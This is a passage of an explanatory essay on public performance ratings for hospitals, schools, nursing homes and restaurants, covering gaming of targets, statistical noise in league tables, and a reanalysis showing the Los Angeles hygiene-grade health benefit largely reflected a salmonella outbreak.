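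Some hospitals brought in extra staff for the week when their performance was measured. Patients who came in that week got faster treatment, but the results exaggerated how well the hospitals did during the rest of the year. Bevan and Hood describe strong allegations that some ambulance services moved depots from the countryside to towns, which made the average response faster but slower for rural patients. They do not estimate how many services did this.

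Patient surveys suggest that waits in emergency departments did get shorter, but by less than the official figures showed. In the official figures, the share of patients who spent less than four hours in the department rose from 77 per cent in 2002 to 96 per cent in 2004–05. In regulators' surveys, the share who reported waiting less than four hours rose from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent in 2004–05. The surveys began slightly later, which may explain some of the difference. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, but there is no obvious reason why they would have misjudged it more in the later survey. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, also found that patients were more satisfied when they spent less time in emergency departments.

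The later comparisons with Wales and Scotland are more reassuring, as they found little sign that shorter waits for operations had harmed care in other ways. But damage in a single clinic may not show up in a national average, and the star ratings would not have revealed it either. Bevan and Hood cite research by Rowan and colleagues (2004) that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

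### Pupils near the pass mark

A target with a cutoff also makes some people count for more than others. If an ambulance can't arrive within eight minutes, the score is the same whether it takes 10 minutes or 20. Schools face a similar incentive when governments publish the share of pupils who pass. If the pass mark is 60, raising one pupil from 58 to 61 improves the school's result, but raising another from 30 to 50 does not.

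Neal and Schanzenbach tested whether teachers in Chicago responded to this incentive in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). The city introduced test-based school accountability in 1996, and No Child Left Behind, a federal law with similar rules, followed in 2002. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils of middling ability but not among the weakest. The evidence of gains among the strongest pupils was mixed. The pass mark was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that its level determined how much time teachers gave to pupils of different abilities.

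Neal and Schanzenbach inferred this from test scores and did not observe lessons. But in their slides about the study, they quote a press account of staff who were told to cross off the pupils who would never pass, then those who would pass if they took the test the next day, and to concentrate on the rest. They also cite Booher-Jennings's fieldwork in Texas, which described how teachers had changed their behaviour. Schools under both Chicago reforms faced sanctions as well as publicity, so the scores don't show what publication alone would have done.

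In the Welsh school study, dropping league tables harmed results most at the schools with the weakest pupils. This seems to suggest that league tables help weak pupils, but the study compares averages for whole schools. A league table could make a weak school try harder while its teachers still neglected the pupils least likely to pass.

Publishing results in only a few subjects could also lead schools to teach less of the others. Neal and Schanzenbach cite a large body of research arguing that test-based accountability greatly affects how much time teachers spend on different topics. Their own study doesn't measure this, since it covers only reading and maths. A change in the timetable alone would not show harm. If a school cuts an hour of history to teach more reading, its pupils may learn less history, or they may understand their history books better. To find out, researchers would need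 a history test that doesn't count towards the school's published score.

### When unpublished quality rises or falls

Quality that the published ratings leave out is most likely to suffer when one person has to choose between two tasks in the same hour, as the eye doctors did. Nurses in care homes face a similar choice, because helping residents wash and dress themselves often takes longer than doing it for them and leaves less time for other work.

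Quality that the ratings do not measure is more likely to improve when it depends on the same things as the published results, such as a well-trained team or a manager who finds faults early. The fall in heart attack deaths in the Ontario trial, if real, could be an example.

Pressure to improve one part of a service may also have little effect on the others. Chen and Dillender followed nursing homes that inspectors had cited for a particular fault and found limited evidence of change in aspects of care that the citation didn't cover. Fixing one published failing therefore won't necessarily improve or harm the rest of the organisation.

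### Attempts to limit the damage

One remedy is to replace the pass mark with a finer scale. C-SAIL, an American research centre on school standards, recommends an index with as many performance categories as possible, and more weight on pupils' progress than on the level they reach. A pupil who rises from 30 to 50 would then improve the school's result. The recommendation follows directly from the Chicago findings, not from a trial of such an index. The index would also do nothing for subjects it leaves out.

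Adding more measures helps only if they carry enough weight in the overall rating. England's star ratings used about 50 targets, but a few key ones largely determined the result, and the ratings still missed poor clinical care. Many important outcomes are also hard to measure fairly. Bevan and Hood point out that, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, incentives distort effort whether there are a few good measures or many poor ones.

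Raising the target whenever organisations meet it stops good performers from slipping to the minimum, but it also gives managers a reason not to do too well if they expect this year's result to become next year's target. Soviet factory directors, for example, learned to exceed their plans only slightly. Setting the same target for every organisation weakens that incentive but allows the best performers to let their standards slip.

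Bevan and Hood proposed keeping some of the measurement unpredictable. Officials would publish the rules for choosing what to measure and when, but reveal the choice only afterwards. Hospitals could not then cancel operations for a measurement week, because they wouldn't know when it was. A regulator could also rotate measures, though this would make results harder to compare from year to year. Bevan and Hood compared the idea to speed cameras, since drivers may know where a camera is without knowing whether it is on. They had no trial of the idea in hospitals.

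The closest evidence, from unannounced nursing home inspections, is discouraging. In addition to the extra nurses, Chen and Dillender found more hours from therapists, dietitians and social workers around an inspection. Vaccination rates also rose, then fell back within two weeks as newly admitted residents replaced vaccinated ones. The temporary staffing increase was larger at for-profit homes, at homes with poor past ratings and in areas with more competition. Shorter, more frequent visits might give managers less time to react, but they would cost more, and Chen and Dillender didn't test them.

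Bevan and Hood also wanted regular data audits and more inspection visits. Audits can catch altered waiting times but not a neglected clinic whose figures nobody asks for. Inspectors are more likely to hear about such a clinic from its staff. Ayres and Braithwaite, whom Bevan and Hood cite, observed that a staff member nearly always gave inspectors a useful tip during nursing home inspections in America and Australia. Staff at a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, where death rates were very high in the 1990s, were distressed by what was happening and might have told a visiting inspector. By the mid-2000s, however, English health regulators were relying less on visits and more on hospitals' self-assessments and data the regulators already had.

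## Chance and error in published ratings

Published scores would partly reflect luck even if they were honest and covered everything that matters. A hospital's published death rate depends on the few hundred patients it happened to treat that year, and this can differ from its true rate, the rate it would have over a huge number of similar patients. Statisticians call this difference sampling error, and it can put a good hospital near the bottom of a league table.

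### How far luck can move a death rate

Take a hospital that performs 200 operations a year and has a true death rate of 2.5 per cent, or five deaths in an average year. If every patient has the same risk, and one death doesn't make another more likely, the chance of exactly k deaths is:

(number of ways to pick k patients out of 200) × 0.025^k × 0.975^(200 − k)

The hospital will have between one and nine deaths in about 96 years out of 100, so its published death rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.5 per cent with no change in its care. It also has a 3 per cent chance in any year of ten or more deaths, which would make its published rate at least double its true rate.

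A 3 per cent risk per hospital matters because league tables cover many hospitals. Among 50 hospitals identical to this one, an average of 1.5 a year would show at least double their true rate, and at least one would do so in 78 years out of 100.

Now suppose that a regulator treats ten deaths as a sign of poor care. A hospital that really is twice as bad, with a true rate of 5 per cent, has only a 55 per cent chance of reaching ten in a given year. This chance of detecting a real problem is the test's statistical power. A stricter rule reduces false alarms but misses more bad hospitals, while a longer period improves detection:

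| Rule for naming a hospital | Chance of naming one with a true rate of 2.5% | Chance of naming one with a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more deaths in a year | 3% | 55% |
| 12 or more deaths in a year | 0.5% | 30% |
| 23 or more deaths in three years | 3% | 92% |

If two of the 50 hospitals were twice as bad as the rest, the ten-death rule would flag an average of 1.1 bad hospitals and 1.4 ordinary ones each year. More than half of the hospitals it flagged would be ordinary, and it would miss nearly half of the bad ones.

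### Intervals and funnels

A publisher can show how uncertain a result is by adding a confidence interval, a range around the published figure. Statisticians construct 95 per cent intervals so that about 95 out of 100 of them contain the true value. If a hospital has ten deaths in 200 operations, the interval for its death rate runs from about 2.4 to 9 per cent, so the true rate could be average or more than three times the average.

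A funnel plot shows many hospitals at once. Each hospital is a dot, with its number of operations on the horizontal axis and its death rate on the vertical one. Curved lines mark how far luck alone would usually move a hospital from the average:

limits = average ± 2 or 3 × √(average × (1 − average) ÷ number of operations)

With an average of 2.5 per cent, the inner limits are 0.3 and 4.7 per cent for 200 operations, and 1.4 and 3.6 per cent for 800. The limits for 800 operations are half as far apart, and this narrowing gives the plot its funnel shape. Readers can see which hospitals stand out without ranking the others. According to the University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter's version became the NHS's standard method. His plots contributed to the 2013 decision to restart children's heart surgery at Leeds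 General Infirmary.

Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, found that the true chance of crossing a limit can be quite different from the stated one. An average hospital should cross the upper outer limit about once in 1,000 years. But because deaths come in whole numbers, the hospital with 200 operations crosses it at 12 deaths, which would happen about five times in 1,000 years.

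For a very large hospital with 5,000 operations, the upper inner limit is only 2.9 per cent, so a small flaw in the risk adjustment could push an average hospital over it. Statisticians call variation beyond what chance would produce overdispersion, and they widen the limits to allow for it. The wider limits can also hide poor care, because nobody knows how much of the extra variation comes from flawed adjustment and how much from real differences in quality.

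Whether a hospital is identified as unusual can also depend on the statistical method. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, applied three standard methods to 41 heart surgery hospitals in England and Wales. Three hospitals were flagged as unusual by at least one method, but only one was flagged by all three, and it had fewer deaths than expected. Only one hospital had significantly more deaths than expected, and only one method flagged it.

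### Shrinking extreme results

Instead of drawing limits, a statistician can move each result towards the average, and move it further when it rests on fewer cases. This is called shrinkage. The weight on an organisation's own result is:

weight = variance between organisations ÷ (variance between organisations + sampling variance)

The variance between organisations measures how much their true rates differ. If they were all identical, the weight would be zero and every hospital's best estimate would be the average. Pavlou and colleagues' figures for heart surgery imply that, around an average of 2.5 per cent, hospitals' true rates would typically differ from it by about 0.7 percentage points. The variance is the square of that, 0.49. For 200 operations the sampling variance is 2.5 × 97.5 ÷ 200, or 1.22, so:

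weight = 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 1.22) = 0.29

estimate after ten deaths = 0.29 × 5% + 0.71 × 2.5% = 3.2%

The best guess is that this hospital is only somewhat worse than average, not twice as bad. If it had performed 2,000 operations with the same 5 per cent death rate, the weight given to its own rate would be 0.80 and its estimated death rate would be 4.5 per cent.

Shrinkage gives better estimates on average. But according to *Differential Safety Between Top-Ranked Cancer Hospitals and Their Affiliates*, it generally makes hospitals with few cases look better than they are. If surgeons who rarely do an operation tend to be worse at it, moving a small hospital's estimate towards the overall average hides the problem. Shrinkage also barely changes the order of a league table when hospitals are of similar size. The ranking hardly changed in *Use of hierarchical models to evaluate performance of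 cardiac surgery centres*, an Italian study of bypass surgery.

### Surgeons with too few operations

Each surgeon does fewer operations than a hospital, so luck affects surgeons' rates more. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League tables and their limitations*, examined 17 of the 87 heart surgeons whom New York named for 1990–92. The surgeons' risk-adjusted death rates ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 per cent, but only three differed significantly from the state average, and only one did after shrinkage towards the mean. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter then simulated thousands of plausible sets of true rates and ranked the surgeons in each. They could confidently place only five of the 17 in the top or bottom half of the ranking.

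Critics found that 46 per cent of New York's surgeons had moved from one half of the rankings to the other in a single year. If the rankings had been pure luck, about 50 per cent would have moved. Yet Jha and Epstein later found that the state's reports did predict patients' chances of survival. Both findings can be true, because much of the luck cancels out when researchers compare whole groups of surgeons, as Jha and Epstein did, but not when a patient compares two surgeons.

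The NHS in England began publishing surgeons' death rates in June 2013. Walker and colleagues calculated how many operations a surgeon would have to do for these rates to reveal poor performance (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons*, July 2013). Bowel cancer surgeons typically did about ten operations a year, and would have needed to do ten times as many to give even a 60 per cent chance of detecting poor performance. Over three years, about three-quarters of heart and hip fracture surgeons did enough operations, compared with only 17 per cent of bowel cancer surgeons and 9 per cent of those who removed stomachs or gullets.

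Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, reached similar conclusions from the published figures. The typical colon cancer surgeon had 55 recorded operations over three years, and the national death rate was 3 per cent. Of 100 surgeons with that caseload and a true death rate of 9 per cent, three times the national rate, only about 20 would have shown up as outliers. In thyroid surgery, which kills fewer than one patient in 1,000, a surgeon was unlikely to do enough operations in a career to reveal a death rate five times the average. All but one of the surgeons in the six specialties had officially acceptable results, but this is little evidence of how many were good.

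Walker and colleagues recommended using outcomes that are more common than death, and reporting results by team or hospital where surgeons do few operations. However, a bad surgeon may go unnoticed in a hospital's combined results if their colleagues are good.

### Schools that rise and fall

School league tables have the same problem. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter looked at the results of A-levels, the exams English pupils take at about 18, for 325 schools and colleges. After adjusting for pupils' earlier GCSE results, they could not reliably rank the two schools in about two-thirds of all possible pairs. Marshall and Spiegelhalter's *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* also called the ranks of fertility clinics "extremely unreliable".

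Parents also need to know how a school will perform in the future. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reckon that children about to start secondary school will take their GCSEs at least six years after the pupils in the latest table. When Leckie and Goldstein (2009), in *The Limitations of Using School League Tables to Inform School Choice*, allowed for the uncertainty in predicting results that far ahead, they could distinguish only a handful of schools with acceptable precision, even using tables that adjusted for pupils' earlier attainment. The University of Bristol's briefing on the research, *School League Tables*, calls the tables "essentially meaningless" for choosing a school. The tables could still put pressure on head teachers, as the Welsh study suggests, because that pressure doesn't depend on parents predicting results accurately.

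American school scores were just as volatile. Kane and Staiger (2002) report in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* that the median elementary school had only 69 pupils in each grade. The 95 per cent interval for an average school of that size ran from about the 25th to the 75th percentile. A few unusually bright or disruptive children, or a dog barking outside on the day of the test, could change a school's score.

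Kane and Staiger measured how much of the movement was temporary by correlating each year's change in a school's score with the next year's change. A lucky year raises the score, and the score then falls back. If scores reflected only luck, the correlation would be −0.5, because luck in the year that two successive changes share adds to the first change and subtracts the same amount from the second. If all changes were permanent and unrelated, the correlation would be zero. For fourth-grade maths in North Carolina it was −0.37, so about three-quarters of the variation in changes was temporary.

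They also estimated how much of the difference between schools was temporary on three common measures:

| Measure | Smallest fifth of schools | Largest fifth of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27% | 13% |
| Average gain by the same pupils over a year | 56% | 34% |
| Change in the average score since the previous year | More than 80% | More than 60% |

Average scores look the most reliable, largely because a school tends to attract similar pupils each year. Measures of pupils' progress are fairer to schools in poor areas but are more affected by chance. Averaging several years of results reduces this problem. The best weighted average of past scores explained more than twice as much of the variation in future performance as a single year did, and simple averages usually achieved over half of that improvement. However, averaging can also make a school or hospital that has recently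 got worse look good for longer.

### Errors that more data do not cure

Averaging doesn't remove errors that push a result in the same direction every time. Suppose one team of nursing home inspectors classes a loose handrail as a minor fault and another classes it as a serious one. A home that always gets the stricter team will look worse than an equally safe home that gets the other team, however many visits go into its score. CMS ranks homes within each state, which allows for differences between states but not between teams in the same state. A regulator could measure the differences between teams by sending two of them to the same home. It could also rotate the teams, so that a home's strict and lenient visits average out.

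When a rating combines several measures, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. In an invented example, hospital A scores 90 for safety and 60 for waiting times, and hospital B scores 70 and 85. With equal weights, B wins by 77.5 to 75. If safety counts for 60 per cent, A wins by 78 to 76. Even perfect data wouldn't settle which hospital is better, because the answer depends on what people value. Harris and Liu (2021), in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, found noteworthy differences between the ratings some American schools received and those they would have received under alternative measures. Each additional measure made less difference, because schools that did well on one tended to do well on others.

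Even a measure as simple as deaths depends on how officials count them. *Comparing hospital mortality* ranked hospitals using three ways of counting deaths within 30 days. The rankings were similar for heart attacks, with correlations of at least 0.82, but for hip fractures the correlation between two of the rankings was only 0.49. Across all hospitals, 3.6 per cent of hip fracture patients died in hospital within 30 days, but including deaths elsewhere raised the figure to about 8 per cent. A hospital that sends patients home early can therefore look safer if the count includes only deaths in hospital.

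Cut-offs between rating bands create additional errors. If a school needs 60 points for a "good" rating and its true score is exactly 60, it has about an even chance of missing the rating, however many pupils take the test. More data reduce the number of schools close enough to the cut-off for luck to matter, but never to zero. Bands also make a school with 59 points look very different from one with 61, and much the same as one with 45.

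Sometimes the test itself is wrong. Kane and Staiger describe a mistake that a test publisher made in 1999 when it matched New York City's new test to the previous year's. The city wrongly sent 9,000 pupils to summer school, and its schools superintendent resigned over scores that the publisher later revised upwards.

### Whether a noisy rating can still motivate

A rating doesn't have to be precise to encourage improvement. A hospital that cuts its true death rate by one percentage point will, on average, cut its published rate by the same amount, even though chance also affects the published rate in any given year. Kane and Staiger also argue that better teaching is so valuable that even a small improvement could justify rewards based on noisy scores. California paid schools an average of $122 per pupil for raising scores by at least 0.03 standard deviations. If that gain reflected real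 learning, it would be worth $2,700 to $6,400 per pupil in future earnings.

This defence is weaker when the consequences depend on crossing a threshold. Under the ten-death rule, a hospital that improves its true death rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent cuts its chance of being named from 55 to 3 per cent. One that improves from 2.5 to 2 per cent cuts its chance only from 3 to 0.7 per cent. The rule therefore puts strong pressure on the worst hospitals and hardly any on the rest to improve. But an ordinary hospital has about a one-in-four chance of exceeding the limit at least once in ten years, and its surgeons may respond by avoiding risky patients.

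Rewards for the best results can also go to the wrong organisations. North Carolina honoured the 25 schools with the largest gains each year. Between 1997 and 2000, 28 per cent of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, compared with 1.2 per cent of the largest tenth, although small and large schools had similar gains on average. Small schools were also more likely to be singled out by the state for help. Large schools had little reason to try for the award, because their results rarely varied enough for them to win it.

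Other rules penalised good schools. In California a school could win an award only if each large enough ethnic or low-income group of pupils also met a target. If each group has an 80 per cent chance of meeting its target, a school with four groups has only a 41 per cent chance of meeting them all. Among the state's smallest schools, diverse ones were much less likely to win than others, although their scores had risen slightly more. Early versions of No Child Left Behind, which Congress later changed, would have punished schools for any year in which they failed to improve. More than 98 per cent of North Carolina's elementary schools would have failed at least once in five years, even though the share of pupils proficient in maths rose from 55 to 70 per cent over that period.

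Luck also makes interventions look more effective than they are, because extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). The hospital with ten deaths in 200 operations has an estimated true rate of 3.2 per cent, which is also the best forecast for next year. Its death rate would be expected to fall by more than a third even if nobody did anything, and a regulator that had just named the hospital could easily take credit for the fall. In 1999 the *Boston Globe* ran a long story about the new teaching methods in Provincetown, where scores had improved more than anywhere else in Massachusetts but only 22 pupils had taken the test.

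Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought rankings could help to pick out organisations for closer study, but not to judge them. Pavlou and colleagues describe a system of this kind for British heart hospitals. A death rate above the inner limit prompts a warning to the hospital, and one above the outer limit may lead to a review. A false alarm then takes up some staff time but does not damage the hospital's reputation. But a hospital with a real problem may go on treating patients who know nothing about the warning.

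## Why some disclosure rules work better than others

An accurate rating will change little if nobody sees it, or if the people who see it can't act on it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared 18 disclosure policies, 15 American and three international, to find out why some worked and others didn't. They call such policies targeted transparency, meaning rules that make organisations publish standardised facts to change specific behaviour. The policies covered subjects as different as company accounts, sex offenders' addresses and genetically modified food.

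In 2000, after a series of fatal accidents involving defective tyres and top-heavy sport utility vehicles (SUVs), the US Congress required ratings of how easily each new model rolls over. Regulators used engineering calculations to give each model one to five stars. In 2001, 30 SUV models got one or two stars and only one got four. By 2005, one model got two stars and 24 got four. The star ratings may not explain all of the improvement, because regulators had changed the test in 2004 and news of the deaths had alarmed buyers.

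The other law, from 1996, created the yearly reports on tap water, which Fung and colleagues count as a failure. The reports used technical terms, were up to a year out of date and didn't let readers compare one town with another. In Washington, D.C., customers read in them that the water was safe while officials knew it contained lead.

### From publication to improvement

The theory describes a cycle that can break at any step. Users notice the published facts and use them in a decision they were already making, such as which car to buy. The organisation sees that their choices have changed, works out why, and changes what it does. This links the selection pathway to the change pathway, although managers may also act early because they expect customers to react.

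Fung and colleagues call a policy effective only if it serves its purpose. Their example is the nutrition label, which Congress introduced to reduce heart disease and other illnesses. If shoppers ignore the label, it has no effect. If they switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has changed their behaviour but is not effective, because their diet is no healthier.

The book's argument amounts to eight conditions, three about users, three about organisations and two about the rule itself:

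| Condition | A policy that met it | A policy that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Users want the facts and can act on them | Company accounts: investors use them to choose shares | Chemical hazard sheets at work: workers find it hard to change jobs or to get managers to use other chemicals |
| Users see the facts when and where they decide | Fuel economy stickers: they are on the cars in the showroom | Toxic releases: home buyers rarely see the figures while looking for a house |
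| Users understand the facts | Rollover ratings: more stars mean a safer car | Terrorism alerts: five colours gave people little idea what to do |
| Users' reactions matter to the organisation | Company accounts: a lower share price makes it dearer to raise money and may cut managers' pay | Toxic releases: a factory loses nothing when its neighbours move away |
| The organisation can still respond | Mortgage lending figures: banks can lend more fairly before they ask regulators to approve a merger | Layoff notices: employers give 60 days' notice, after they have made the decision |
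| The organisation knows why users reacted | Company accounts: managers closely follow how investors respond | Nutrition labels: sales may fall because of the label or because of a rival's advertising |
| Reactions serve the rule's purpose | Mortgage lending figures: campaigners and the law both want less discrimination | Sex offenders' addresses: some residents harassed offenders, and a few killed them |
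| The rule improves over time | Rollover ratings: Congress demanded a better test and later put the stars on showroom stickers | Nutrition labels: they left out trans fats long after scientists had warned about them |

A disclosure rule can work when other people read the figures on users' behalf. Few people who apply for a mortgage look at a bank's lending record, but community groups use it to put pressure on the bank, and regulators consult it when the bank wants to merge. Workers have less help with chemical hazard sheets. In one test, workers understood only about 60 per cent of the contents, and most workers have no union to explain the rest.

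### What a comparison of eight cases can prove

Fung and colleagues rated eight of the 18 policies in detail, building on a 2006 article they wrote with Elena Fagotto. They rated company accounts, mortgage lending figures and restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles as highly effective. They rated nutrition labels, toxic release reports and chemical hazard sheets as moderately effective, and layoff notices and the heart surgery reports in New York and Pennsylvania as ineffective. They concluded that the most effective policies provided information that both users and organisations had come to use in their routine decisions.

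With eight conditions and only eight policies, however, many other explanations would fit the results equally well. Publishing mortgage figures, for instance, may have worked mainly because regulators could block a merger. Fung and colleagues also chose only established policies that researchers had already studied, and they acknowledge that this introduced bias.

They also used the same research to judge both how well each policy met the conditions and how well it had worked. Their treatment of heart surgery shows how much room this left for judgement. They list six studies of whether the reports achieved their aim, and class four as finding the reports effective and two as finding them moderately effective, yet their overall verdict is "ineffective". They also list several studies in which patients and doctors hardly responded to the reports, but they define a policy's success by whether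 care improved. Toxic releases got almost the same marks as heart surgery on the conditions, but a better verdict.

Comparing cases is better at showing where a policy broke down, as when layoff notices arrive too late. It can also show that a condition isn't essential, because one clear exception is enough. The water reports may be such an exception. In Bennear and Olmstead's study, published a year after the book, mailing the reports to customers reduced violations, even though they were hard to read and households couldn't change supplier. One possible reason is that managers fear embarrassment whether or not customers understand the reports.

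### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades are a good test of the theory because they seem to meet all its conditions about users. Since January 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed a grade of A, B or C based on an inspection that covers about 100 items. Diners see the grade at the door, understand it at once and can usually eat somewhere else. Restaurants depend on diners for income.

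In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the inspection grades given to Los Angeles restaurants. They found that inspection scores rose, and that customers spent more at restaurants with high grades and less at those with a C. They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. In 1998 alone, these admissions fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent elsewhere in the state.

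Each city in the county decided whether to make restaurants display their grade. Hospital admissions fell by about as much where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory. This is consistent with unravelling, in which restaurants choose to show their grades because customers would assume the worst if they didn't. But restaurants in the voluntary cities may instead have expected display to become compulsory soon.

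The fall in illness became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after 2003. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the result was cited in 61 per cent of the policy debates they identified. Fung and colleagues also relied on it, citing three works as evidence that the grades were effective, but Jin and Leslie co-wrote all three.

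### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and colleagues came to challenge the finding while designing a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They noticed that hospital admissions varied too much from year to year for anyone to detect even a 20 per cent fall. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended Jin and Leslie's five years of hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. They also collected the reports of food-borne illness that doctors and laboratories must send to health authorities.

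The longer records revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It affected the south of the state, peaked around 1994 and came mainly from eggs, many of them apparently from a single large farm. Producers then began testing for salmonella and vaccinating hens. Jin and Leslie's data started in 1995, so they saw the decline without the peak. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades, but its salmonella cases fell just as far:

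| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Between 1997 and 1999 the rate fell by 8.2 in Los Angeles and by 9.3 in Orange County, so a difference-in-differences comparison of the two would show no benefit from the grades.

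Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. They applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had changed its policy. They found a fall of roughly a quarter there, as they did when they repeated the original analysis for Los Angeles.

They also found a flaw in the original calculation. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, because restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect them. The full calculation is:

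effect = (change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles − the same change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − the same change elsewhere)

Both teams measured changes on a logarithmic scale, on which −0.19 is a fall of about 17 per cent. Food-borne admissions changed by −0.19 both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 and 0.09. The effect is therefore:

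(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

Jin and Leslie's model instead assumed that outside Los Angeles the two kinds of illness followed the same trend. In effect, it replaced both of the outside changes with their average, −0.05:

(−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05) = −0.27

That would look like a 24 per cent fall caused by the grades, even though whatever had happened in Los Angeles had also happened nearby.

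### What remains of the original finding

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They agreed that the corrected model was more trustworthy and that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of Southern California. Compared with the rest of the state, however, the corrected model still shows a fall of about 18 per cent where display was compulsory. The dispute is therefore mainly about which places to compare. Jin and Leslie suggested that the grades might also have made food safer in neighbouring counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison.

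Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave good reasons to doubt that the benefit spread outwards from Los Angeles. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline there began four years before the grades. If the benefit had spread, hospital admissions should have fallen in Los Angeles first and elsewhere later, but they fell everywhere at once. Handan-Nader and Ho also added data from 1993 and 1994 to Jin and Leslie's test of whether the areas were comparable. The test showed that Los Angeles and Northern California were not, because their admissions had followed different paths before the grades.

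The outbreak is the better explanation, but the new analysis doesn't prove that the grades had no effect on health. Using the rest of Southern California as the comparison, it estimates that compulsory display had zero effect, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 18 per cent to a rise of about 22 per cent. A modest benefit would be almost impossible to detect, because Los Angeles hospitals admitted only about 213 people a year with salmonella in the late 1990s and a few outbreaks can account for most such cases.

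Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, on customers and inspection scores. The shift in customers fits the first half of the cycle. The rise in scores is harder to interpret, because inspectors may have become more generous once a low score could drive customers away. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil founded, reports some evidence of this, although its website also repeats the claim that hospital admissions fell by 13 to 20 per cent.

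Inspectors have also made grades less reliable in other cities. In *Fudging the nudge* (2012), Ho found grade inflation in San Diego, where an A became less informative as more restaurants received one. Ho also found that New York's inspectors scored restaurants too inconsistently for the grades to be reliable, and that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement staff. A grade can therefore be easy to see and understand but still be a poor guide to conditions in the kitchen.

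The Los Angeles grades were meant to reduce illness, so they no longer count as a proven success by Fung and colleagues' own definition. This removes the theory's clearest example but doesn't refute its conditions, which may still make people more likely to respond. However, a response from customers is not enough to show that the public is safer.

### Testing one condition at a time

Later studies have tested some of the conditions by changing how people receive a result without changing the result itself. *Digitizing Disclosure* examined what happened when the review website Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent compared with higher-scoring ones. Yelp then added a warning to the pages of the worst restaurants, and intentions fell by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants with a warning were also less likely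 to receive a second one. This is stronger evidence that presentation matters than a comparison of hygiene grades with layoff notices, which differ in almost every respect. However, the study measured customers' intentions and inspectors' scores and did not measure illness.

In the Rajasthan experiment, scores rose only when parents as well as schools received the comparison, which supports the condition that the facts must reach users. Estimated health risk fell more in the American states that turned toxic release figures into readable reports, which supports the condition that users must understand the facts. The published figures did not have to change in either case.

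Accuracy matters more than the Los Angeles example suggests. Figlio and Lucas (2004), cited by Ho and colleagues, found that school grades affected house prices at first, but that the effect faded because the grades fluctuated so much by chance. Buyers apparently learned to discount them. Ho recommends that cities publish detailed inspection records alongside the single letter grade shown to diners, so that researchers and journalists can check whether inspectors are consistent.

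## Ratings that no law requires

Los Angeles restaurants have to let inspectors into their kitchens, but private raters usually have to work from what an organisation publishes or agrees to hand over, and they can't fine anyone for a bad result. Campaign groups, academics and magazines rate organisations this way, and some now rate AI companies. The best test of whether such ratings change anything comes from China.

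### A pollution index for Chinese cities

Since 2008 China's central government has required cities to publish information about pollution, such as which factories broke the rules and how officials dealt with residents' complaints. Many cities publish only some of it. The Institute for Public and Environmental Affairs (IPE), a Chinese environmental group, checks cities' websites and gives each city a score out of 100 for how open it is about pollution, not for how clean it is. A city that fully complies with the national rules gets 60 points, and it can earn the rest by making the information timely and easy to use.

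*Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial that used the index. The researchers chose 50 cities that the index had not covered, paired them by similar scores, and picked one city from each pair at random. IPE published the scores of these 25 cities, and the researchers sent the report to each city's environmental bureau. They scored the other 25 cities without telling anyone.

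| Average score | Before | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cities with published scores | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| 25 cities with secret scores | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |

The cities with published scores gained 13.5 points in two years, while the other cities gained 6.5, probably because the central government was putting more pressure on all cities. Publication therefore accounts for only about 7 points. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the first year, but the second-year result is borderline. Publication may have had a larger effect, because cities with secret scores also improved more if IPE had published the score of another city in their province. However, the researchers chose cities that they expected to respond.

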